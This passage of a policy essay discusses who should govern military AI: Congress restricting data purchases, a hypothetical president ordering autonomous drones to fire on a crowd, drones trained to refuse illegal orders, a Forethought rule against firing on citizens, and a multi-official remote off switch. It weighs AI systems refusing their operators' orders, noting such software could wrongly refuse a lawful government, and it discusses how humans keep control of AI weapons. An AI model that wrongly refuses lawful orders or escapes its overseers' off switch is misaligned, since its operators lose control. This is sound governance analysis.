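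Congress has the best claim to decide this case. Nobody is in immediate danger, so Congress has months to act, and a ban on buying the records would apply to every agency, whichever model it used. If Congress voted openly to allow the programme, a company could no longer argue that the law had failed to keep up. It could still decline to take part, but it would have little justification for organising its rivals to refuse too.

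### An unlawful order to use force at home

Suppose a president who has lost an election orders autonomous drones to fire on an unarmed crowd outside the legislature. Thayer and Michael defend lawful operations, so their argument doesn't oblige a company to help. Even an "all lawful uses" clause excludes the order, but the clause can't stop the drones, and neither can a developer that is unable to monitor its model or switch it off. New legislation would add little, since the order is already illegal and a court might take days to respond.

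Training the drones to refuse illegal orders could work if the software recognised the order as illegal. But the president would probably describe the crowd as armed rebels and cite the Insurrection Act, which allows presidents to use troops against a rebellion. The software would have to judge the facts and the law within minutes. It could also wrongly refuse to help a lawful government facing a real putsch, like the one de Gaulle faced in 1961.

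Forethought tentatively suggests a simpler rule that would bar fully autonomous weapons from ever firing on a country's own citizens at home. Human soldiers would have to deal with any insurrection, and they could refuse, as many conscripts did in Algeria. The software would need less legal judgement under this rule. But a lawful government would have fewer weapons against a real uprising, and a president who controlled the software might remove the rule.

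A developer that added this rule voluntarily might be designated a supply chain risk. If Congress required the rule, the Pentagon could hardly object to a supplier that followed it, and the supplier could not drop it to win a contract. Forethought also proposes a human-controlled remote off switch. If the developer alone held the switch, its chief executive could stop a coup but could also disarm the country, so it would be safer to require several officials from different branches of government to agree before anyone used it.
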